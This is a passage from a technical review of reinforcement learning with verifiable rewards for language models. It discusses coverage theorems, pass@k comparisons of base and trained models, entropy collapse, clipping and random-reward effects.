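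Foster and colleagues consider algorithms that can learn about a model only by sampling from it, and they count samples and grader calls separately. Their main assumptions are that training adjusts a linear function of fixed features, roughly like training only a network's last layer, and that this simplified model can represent the optimum. They prove that in the hardest cases an algorithm must either grade at least one eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of the order of

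min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_cov }

where d is the number of features. The proof uses one problem with a single hidden good response. The algorithm may sample from any model in the family, but nearly all of them also give that response very little probability. It can either search through an enormous space of parameters or keep sampling from the starting model until the response turns up.

Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that limits the number of grader calls even when coverage is poor. It draws many responses from the starting model but grades only those whose features differ enough from the features of responses already graded. The number of grader calls therefore does not depend on coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov. This could help when a grader is slow, but the model must still produce the good response.

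Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the optimum almost always chooses the right token at each step, while the starting model chooses it half the time. The ratio between their probabilities is about 2 for each token, but it can reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for a 50-token response. Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can return to a partial response and try other continuations, the number of samples it needs can depend on the token-level ratio. The proof also assumes that a token-by-token linear model can represent the optimum. Standard GRPO does not get this benefit because it samples and grades whole attempts.

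Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study the policy gradient itself, again in a linear model with fixed features. Each problem has exactly one correct response of N tokens, and the features separate each correct token from the wrong ones by a margin γ. If the sampling distribution gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient reaches a success rate of 1 − ε after about

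(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

graded attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α term is 10,000 for a response at 1 in 10,000 and a trillion for one at 10⁻¹². When the starting model is little better than random guessing on a problem, the number can grow exponentially with N in the worst case. A grader that checks the response after every token removes the exponential growth. In an accompanying experiment, samples whose correct response started with a probability near zero stayed there when training used only the final outcome, but improved when it used token-by-token rewards.

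Another result concerns best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile that compares a model π̂ with a distribution π that performs the task well:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random problem and y is drawn from π. The profile is the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than π does. Suppose π always gives the correct answer. The model gives it a probability of 1% on nine tenths of the problems and one in a million on the rest. The ratios are 100 and 1,000,000, so the coverage profile at N = 1,000 is 10%, and best-of-1,000 fails on about a tenth of the problems.

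Chen and colleagues prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. Their proof of necessity does not cover GRPO, where they call the relationship "less well understood". They also prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when its usual loss, cross-entropy, remains high. This result assumes that the pre-training data include good responses to the task and that the model family can represent the data distribution. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@N when N was large. A checkpoint that predicts text better may therefore be less likely to produce rare solutions.

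### From one update to a whole run

None of these theorems limits what a whole training run can do to an ordinary language model. The zero-probability theorem applies to responses with exactly zero probability, which softmax rules out, and the formula for the KL optimum ignores how much sampling it takes to find successes. Empirical support depends on the number of samples chosen, and the coverage lower bounds describe the hardest cases for simplified models. Training can make a practically unsampled response likely because the sampling distribution changes during the run and all problems share the same parameters. Whether a particular run can do so is an empirical question.

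After each update, the changed model generates the next attempts. Suppose the starting model begins a function by sorting the input once in 1,000 attempts. After that line, a simple continuation works half the time, and a more sophisticated one has a probability of one in 1,000, so the full sophisticated solution starts at one in a million. Rewarding the simple solution could raise the probability of the sorting line to 90%. Even if the sophisticated continuation became a tenth as likely after that line, that full solution would appear 90 times as often as before, although training had never sampled it.

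Wu and colleagues offer a second theorem meant to cover small positive probabilities. They assume that training never samples the response as a success, so only the suppression of failures can raise its probability. Treating the scores at each token position as separately adjustable, they show that K updates with step size η can multiply the probability of a T-token response by at most exp(2ηTK). They conclude that the response stays negligible, since any fixed multiple of a vanishing ε also vanishes. In practice, however, the threshold ε is a fixed positive number, and the factor can be huge. With η = 0.01, T = 50 and K = 100, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the bound does not rule out a large increase. The assumption that the response never appears also becomes less plausible as a run gets longer, and their measurements include a few correct answers that crossed the threshold.

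Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran their locked-chest puzzles with small models trained from scratch. When the switch to the other tool appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pre-training games, no run learned it within the standard budget of 102,400 attempts, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget. Training can also make discovery harder by changing the model's distribution. In the unsuccessful runs with rare switches, training kept rewarding the familiar tool and removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the model had given to the other one.

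Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, training can improve it on a problem where it never tried the right action. The puzzles in that study had nine tested rules, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool. In one run, the model never sampled the alternative tool for one rule during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures, because doing so had worked on other rules.

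Evidence that updates carry over also exists for models with billions of parameters. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed what training had changed in a model into a very short description. An update that takes only a few bits to describe has no room for a separate correction to each training problem, so any broad improvement must come from something the problems have in common. They prove that, with high probability, the average reward on new problems from the same distribution falls below the measured training reward by no more than

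(1 + 1/√n) × √( (C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / (2m) )

for rewards between 0 and 1. C is the length of the description in bits, m the number of training problems, n the number of attempts per problem used for the measurement, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 100 bits, 10,000 problems, many attempts per problem and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 6.4 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues applied the bound to mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database query writing. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% higher than the starting model's. The guarantee covers the average accuracy of a compressed student model trained to imitate an RLVR-trained model. It does not show that any of the newly solved problems had been outside the starting model's empirical support.

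Sharing parameters does not guarantee that an improvement will transfer. The linear model of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also uses one set of weights for all problems, yet the amount of training it needs is still exponential in the worst case. An improvement transfers only if the problems share a useful skill and the model succeeds with that skill at some point during training. In the puzzle experiment, the untried tool became likely on one rule only because switching had earned rewards on others.

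## What comparisons before and after training show

Researchers test whether RLVR has made new problems solvable by sampling many attempts from a model before and after training and comparing the pass@k scores. Sharpening means that training raises the probability of solutions the starting model already sometimes finds, without adding new ones, so the score rises at low k but stays level or falls at high k. Expansion means that the trained model solves problems the starting model practically never solves within a stated number of attempts. A single training run can have both effects, on different problems.

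### Where the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in April 2025. For mathematics, they took trained models that other groups had released and compared each with its base model. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, included no worked examples in the prompts, and sampled between 128 and 1,024 responses for most problems.

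With one attempt (k = 1), the trained models did better on every mathematics test set. Their lead shrank as k grew, and the base models passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results showed the same pattern, although they led by nearly 30 points at low k.

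The code tests used two pairs of models. CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, starting from a Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepCoder-14B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses. Yue and colleagues tested the smaller pair on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. They tested the larger pair only on LiveCodeBench because of the computation required. The curves showed the same pattern as in mathematics.

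The curves reflect which individual problems each model solved. In one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and CodeR1 solved 20. CodeR1 failed four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

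Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to follow the change over time. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark, and held back another 821 for testing.

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
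| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Late training mostly helped with the training problems, and it made rare solutions to other problems harder to find.

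The early losses were small, and some scores rose. At step 150, pass@256 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, was 97.2%, one percentage point higher than before training. Reinforce++, one of six algorithms in the same comparison, scored slightly above the starting model at k = 256 on all three problem sets. The claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve therefore depends more on long runs than on short ones.

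### Perplexity and distillation

A trained model might solve the same problems as its base model but by new methods. To check, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity, which for a response y of T tokens is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1.25 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 80%. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses, so it already tended to produce responses like these. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

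Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a crude measure here because it averages over tokens. Suppose the base model gives one decisive step in a 1,000-token response a probability of one in a million. Compared with a step the model was certain of, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet it makes the whole response a million times less likely. Low perplexity therefore shows that the text is ordinary on the whole, but can't rule out that it contains a rare idea.

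Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's responses, and its pass@k curve was well above the base model's throughout. A teacher's text can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, so the student can learn them without first sampling them itself.

That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the choice of data. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, the GRPO variant. Across MATH500, Minerva and a set of olympiad problems, fine-tuning gained 92 problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts and lost 45, while DAPO gained 43 and lost 107. DAPO still did better with a single attempt, scoring 85.0% on MATH500 against 78.2% for fine-tuning.

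### Counting problems kept, gained and lost

An average score can stay the same while a model learns to solve some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted every problem by whether only the starting model, only the trained model, both or neither had solved it. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters got 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each problem in science, code, logic, language or factual recall. The 14-billion-parameter models got half as many attempts and were not tested on LiveCodeBench.

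| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 is the product of an extended training run. It could solve 2,436 of the 3,404 problems, against 2,563 for its starting model.

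Some of the changes in this table are due to chance. If two models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 37% chance of failing every time in a sample of that size. About 23% of such problems would then count as gained and another 23% as lost, even though nothing had changed. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, but ProRL's 175 losses far outnumber its 48 gains. The Phi-4 model's 23 losses and 16 gains are much weaker evidence, since 39 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

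Separate figures for code and factual questions are available for an earlier checkpoint, ProRL-1.5B-v1, at 2,048 attempts per problem. The SimpleQA row covers 433 questions, a random tenth of that test set, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Test set | Starting model | After training | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4% | 43.0% | 129 | 10 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.5% | 42.0% | 54 | 1 | 3 |
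| LiveBench coding | 62.5% | 56.2% | 67 | 5 | 13 |
| SimpleQA | 23.3% | 18.0% | 75 | 3 | 26 |

The trained model missed a quarter of the SimpleQA answers that its starting model had found. It may not have forgotten them, because within 2,048 attempts a model that guesses many different names will hit more right answers by luck than one that repeats the same few. The code losses are harder to explain by lucky guessing, but they nearly disappear in the larger models. On LiveCodeBench v5, AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained five problems and lost six, and Skywork-OR1-7B gained five and lost seven.

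Wu and colleagues also found clear gains on a few families of generated puzzles. They attribute some of these gains to training that combined fragments the starting model could already produce, and others to formatting. In a dice puzzle, for instance, the grader expected a plain fraction such as 3/8, but the starting model often wrote it in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They changed the grading to accept such replies, which is why their results on these puzzles differ from those of ProRL's developers.

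*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also attributes much of the gain from short training runs to formatting. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one of them at least once in 64 sampled attempts, and on average 23.5% of attempts succeeded. Correct solutions were therefore already common before training, but greedy decoding missed them. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning beyond the formatting.

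### Lucky answers at high k

Critics of these comparisons object that lucky guesses can inflate scores at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the base model's guesses are more varied than the trained model's, the base model could outscore it at high k by luck alone.

Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the written-out reasoning that leads to it. In their literature review, Wu and colleagues report that RLVR encourages correct reasoning more strongly when judged by this metric than when judged by pass@k. They kept pass@k for their own counts but describe it as a proxy that mainly measures whether a model can retrieve a solution.

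Yue and colleagues read responses by hand to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning or luck. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model solved 24 of its 25 by valid reasoning at least once, and the trained model solved 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had valid reasoning for five of six rarely solved problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had it for four of six. The pass@k curves on the 18 problems resembled those on the full set.

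Hand-checking is fallible too. Yue and colleagues print a base model's response to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The response reaches the right answer, 73, but makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later puts 805 where the sum is 905. The method is sound, so a reader might reasonably accept the response, but it would fail a strict check of every step.

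The code results are better evidence against the objection about guessing, because unit tests are hard to pass by luck and the curves crossed on code too. Guessing may still inflate the base models' lead on AIME and SimpleQA, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

### The choice of k and temperature

Whether a study finds sharpening or expansion can depend on how many attempts it allows per problem. Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about 40 problems and the starting model about 5, but with 100 attempts, the starting model solves nearly all 100 and the trained model about 80.

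| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 56% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A study that measured only up to k = 16 would report a large improvement at every k, even though training had made a fifth of the problems unsolvable for the model.

This may explain why two studies of DeepCoder found opposite results, which can both be right. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) compared DeepCoder and a second trained model with the 14-billion-parameter model both were trained from. On LiveCodeBench, both beat the starting model at the largest k tested, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for DeepCoder. But the researchers drew 20 samples per problem, and the usual estimator does not work for k larger than the number of samples, so their curves probably end at k = 20.

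*LUMOS* (2026) also tested code, on HumanEval and MBPP, but compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning instead of with the starting model. RLVR had a clear advantage in mathematics but none in code at up to eight attempts. On HumanEval, the two methods were about equal at k = 1, and fine-tuning pulled ahead as k grew. In the fixed-data experiment in mathematics, fine-tuning was also better at high k, but DAPO was better at low k.

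Sampling temperature could also bias the comparison. Training usually lowers a model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, so sampling both models at a temperature of 0.6 might put the trained one at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at 0.6. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems from another American competition, this required a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's at high k. Raising both temperatures would also have been unfair, because the base model became incoherent above 1.0 while the trained model barely changed.

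For someone who needs one good answer and has no grader to pick it out of a thousand, the trained model was still the better choice in nearly all of these comparisons.

### Starting from a pre-training checkpoint

Many of the models in these comparisons had learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. For example, ProRL and DeepCoder both started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. If this fine-tuning has already widened the range of problems a model can solve, reinforcement learning has less to add.

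In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained each checkpoint in three ways: GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per question, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO on the same questions. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K with up to 32 attempts per problem.

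Direct reinforcement learning already worked at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% and substantially improving pass@8 and pass@32. In the usual sequence, fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and the GRPO stage that followed lowered it slightly but raised pass@1. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to these questions, so reinforcement learning mainly refined them.

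From 10 billion tokens onward, applying reinforcement learning directly to the raw checkpoint led to about the same final pass@32 as fine-tuning first. Reinforcement learning therefore looks like expansion when the final model is compared with the raw checkpoint, and like sharpening when it is compared with the fine-tuned model. A claim that RLVR expands or sharpens a model means little without a stated starting point.

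Earlier fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics runs that Yue and colleagues examined also began from base models, and the trained models still scored below those base models at high k. Those base models were much more capable, which left less room for training to expand the set of problems they could solve. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so only 19 problems remained. On Omni-MATH, however, nearly a third of the problems were unsolved before training, and pass@256 still fell. The difference in k matters too, since 32 attempts may be too few to show the base model overtaking the trained one.

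The early gains also depended on the random seed. With some seeds, training from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve the model at all, and the headline figures exclude those runs. Direct reinforcement learning compared less favorably with fine-tuning on the harder MATH problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small one but gained no more from training. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pre-training made the gains much larger, and checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This fits the coverage theorems, in which learning is easier when the starting model already gives good responses some probability.

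### Training with and without a task reward

If RLVR only made a model's most likely responses even more likely, it should be possible to get the same effect without a grader. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by training a model towards the responses to which it already gave the highest probability. The paper calls this "distribution sharpening", a narrower use of the term than the one above. In the main version, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the starting model, log q(y | x), and no program checks the answer. The paper compared this with an ordinary task reward for correct answers, using the same training code, eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

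Both rewards favour the most likely response when it is correct. When it is wrong, the likelihood reward makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, while the task reward favours any correct alternative among the attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two years of AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
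| None (starting model) | 29.5% | 45.6% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 40.9% | 66.7% | 32.2% | 52.2% |
| Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% | 28.5% | 53.3% |
| Likelihood reward, last checkpoint | 12.0% | 23.3% | 19.9% | 25.6% |

The task reward gave the highest pass@1 and kept training stable, while the likelihood reward helped at first but then caused the model to collapse. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to response length. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so the most likely responses tend to be short. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response has a probability of about 35% and a hundred-token response about 0.003%. When they scored every response at a fixed length, which removed the advantage of ending early, the collapse largely went away.

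The table also shows that a rise in pass@16 is not enough to establish that a model has learned anything new from its successes. The best likelihood-trained checkpoint reached 60.0% pass@16 on AIME 2024, up from 45.6%, and slightly exceeded the last task-reward checkpoint on AIME 2025, even though its reward carried no information about which answers were right.

The smaller models' results look more like ordinary sharpening. With the task reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 58.3% to 66.9% at pass@1 on MATH500, but only from 87.5% to 87.9% at pass@16. On Minerva, its pass@16 fell from 47.8% to 47.4%. Mittal and colleagues make a good case that a task reward does more than amplify a model's existing preferences, but their experiments stop at 16 attempts, so they don't show whether it makes new problems solvable.

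### Model size and frontier systems

All of these experiments use open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Some of the small models solved problems after training that they had not solved before, so Verma's chapter title in the handbook, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", goes too far as a general statement even for small models.

These figures don't establish a trend with model size, and they can't be extended to models many times larger. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter models lost only 23 problems each, but they also had different training recipes, fewer attempts per problem and starting scores near the ceiling on several test sets. The 9-point deficit on Minerva came from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters.

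The kind of task may matter as much as size. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might overcome the limit by interacting with an environment over several turns, and some search agents have since improved their pass@k at every k tested.

By late 2026, frontier systems had proved long-open theorems, so trained AI systems can reach new results. It is unclear from these proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed, because such systems also depend on pre-training, fine-tuning, very many attempts and, in some cases, human guidance. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to test the same system's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools, help and number of attempts.

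## How training narrows the model's later attempts

RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so each update changes the data for the next one. When an attempt succeeds, similar attempts become more likely, and later groups of attempts contain fewer alternatives to compare. This makes the model more reliable, but it can also stop the model from trying other solutions that work.

### Two equally good strategies

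Suppose a coding problem has two solutions, one that sorts the input and one that uses a lookup table. The model tries each half the time, and small mistakes make each fail the tests half the time. In one group of eight attempts, four sort and four use the table. By luck, three of the sorting attempts pass but only one of the table attempts does. If each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, the advantages add up to +2 for sorting and −2 for the table. If the model had a single adjustable number, the log-odds of sorting, the gradient would be 2/8 = 0.25. An exaggerated step of size 1 would raise sorting's share from 50% to 56%.

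The next group could just as easily push the other way. Because the two strategies succeed equally often, the average push is zero whatever the current share. Nothing pulls the model back to an even split, so the share drifts at random.

The drift slows near the extremes. When sorting has a 95% share, about 66% of groups of eight contain no lookup-table attempts, and at 99% about 92% contain none. In those groups the sorting attempts' advantages add up to zero, so the shares don't change. In this toy model, the typical change in share from one group is more than 100 times smaller at 99 to 1 than at an even split. A model can therefore drift quickly toward one approach and then take a very long time to return to an even mix.

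Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analysed a policy that chooses between two options and receives a reward that does not depend on its choice. They found that, with small steps and no clipping, the policy becomes more concentrated on average when the more common option has a probability below 82.4%, and spreads out slightly on average when that probability is higher. Chance alone can therefore make a model favour one strategy, but does not steadily drive it to use only that strategy.

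In a real model, the more common strategy also gets more practice. If training raises sorting's success rate to 60% while the lookup table's stays at 50%, training then systematically pushes the model towards sorting. The lookup table might have improved just as much with the same practice.

Continued training can also undo earlier progress. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but later lost the ability to solve some of these, along with other problems that the starting model could solve.

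### Token-level and answer-level entropy

At one position in a response, with next-token probabilities π(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats: two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Token-level entropy is the average of H over the positions in the model's responses. Answer-level entropy applies the same formula to final answers, after adding the probabilities of all responses that reach the same answer.

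Token-level entropy and answer-level entropy can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model writes 100-token responses to a question. Its first token determines whether it answers 73 or 75, with equal probability, and the other 99 tokens are always the same. Its token-level entropy is 0.69/100, or about 0.007, and its answer-level entropy is 0.69. After training, it always answers 73 but chooses between two equally likely tokens at ten points in the response. Token-level entropy has risen tenfold to 0.07, while answer-level entropy has fallen to zero. Wu and colleagues observed this combination in some of the trained models they tested, which had higher token-level entropy after training but gave fewer distinct answers.

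Most research on the subject tracks token-level entropy because it is easy to compute during training. Its rapid fall towards zero is known as entropy collapse.

### The fitted relation between entropy and performance

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7% of the gain.

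The relation between validation accuracy R and token-level entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at H = 0.5 and rises to 50% as H falls to zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the highest accuracy the curve allows is b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

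They explained the fall in entropy with a covariance. For a simplified model with a separate score for every token in every context, one policy gradient step with learning rate η changes the entropy at a position by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(v), π(v) A(v) )

where A(v) is the advantage of token v. If the tokens the model already prefers also tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it was larger on easy problems, where the model's favourite responses were more often right.

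Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that this estimate says little about individual positions. Across three Qwen models, its rank correlation with the measured change in token-level entropy was only 0.04 to 0.08. They derived a different estimate, whose correlation was 0.61 to 0.72. In it, the token's advantage multiplies a factor that depends on its probability π and the entropy H at that position:

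−π(1 − π)(log π + H)

The factor is negative when a token's probability π is above exp(−H) and positive when it is below. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, exp(−H) is about 0.72, so the factor is negative for the more likely token and positive for the other.

| | Common token (90%) | Rare token (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful attempt | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| In a failed attempt | entropy rises | entropy falls |

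The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so learning from successes usually lowers entropy and learning from failures usually raises it. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained on successes alone, and stayed high when they trained on failures alone. This fits the earlier experiment in which a model that learned only from successes lost its rarer solutions. The covariance may still describe the average trend of a run, which is what Cui and colleagues compared it with.

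A model can improve without using up its entropy, so the performance curve's ceiling of b − a applies only to runs in which entropy collapses. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. After an initial drop, entropy recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues had cautioned that the curve might not be universal, and their own methods for preserving entropy also beat ordinary GRPO.

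Higher entropy does not reliably mean better performance. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, which trained only on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was +0.42 on AIME 2024 but −0.89 on LiveCodeBench. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance peaks at an intermediate level of exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

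Low entropy can also make a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Lowering entropy further made this worse.

### Clipping and rare tokens

GRPO's clip leaves a rare token less absolute room to rise than a common one. *DAPO* (2025) illustrates this with two tokens from successful attempts and the usual clip range of 0.2. The token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. The clip never stops the one that starts at 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1.

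Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens. Reinforcing such a token when it appears in a successful attempt would raise entropy, so the upper clip blocks some updates that would keep the model's attempts varied.

To fix this, DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28, so the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch. If the clip were a hard limit and every batch raised the token's probability as far as the clip allowed, the token would need 22 batches to pass 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. In practice it takes longer, because a token at 1% is missing from most groups.

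The lower limit stays unchanged because loosening it would let rare tokens in failed attempts lose more of their probability, which would concentrate the distribution further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn while training on mathematics. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, an upper limit of 0.28 prevented entropy collapse and even raised entropy during training. The benefit for accuracy is less certain. Cui and colleagues found that the change raised average accuracy on seven mathematics test sets only from 38.6% to 38.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 47.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Performance improved early, then levelled off and declined. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a similar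 stall and attributes it to entropy growing too large. Early in that run, the responses contained varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by steps 80 to 200 they had settled into rigid templates built around "so" and "let", even though token-level entropy was high.

### Random rewards

Clipping is also part of one explanation for why even random rewards can improve some models. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved markedly on MATH500 when a coin flip decided each reward. Several other model families did not benefit.

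A random reward should have no average effect on the model, because the updates for and against any response cancel out. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping upsets this balance by leaving common tokens more room to rise than rare ones. Repeated random updates would then gradually favour what the model already tends to do. If its usual response is correct, its accuracy would rise even though the reward is unrelated to correctness.

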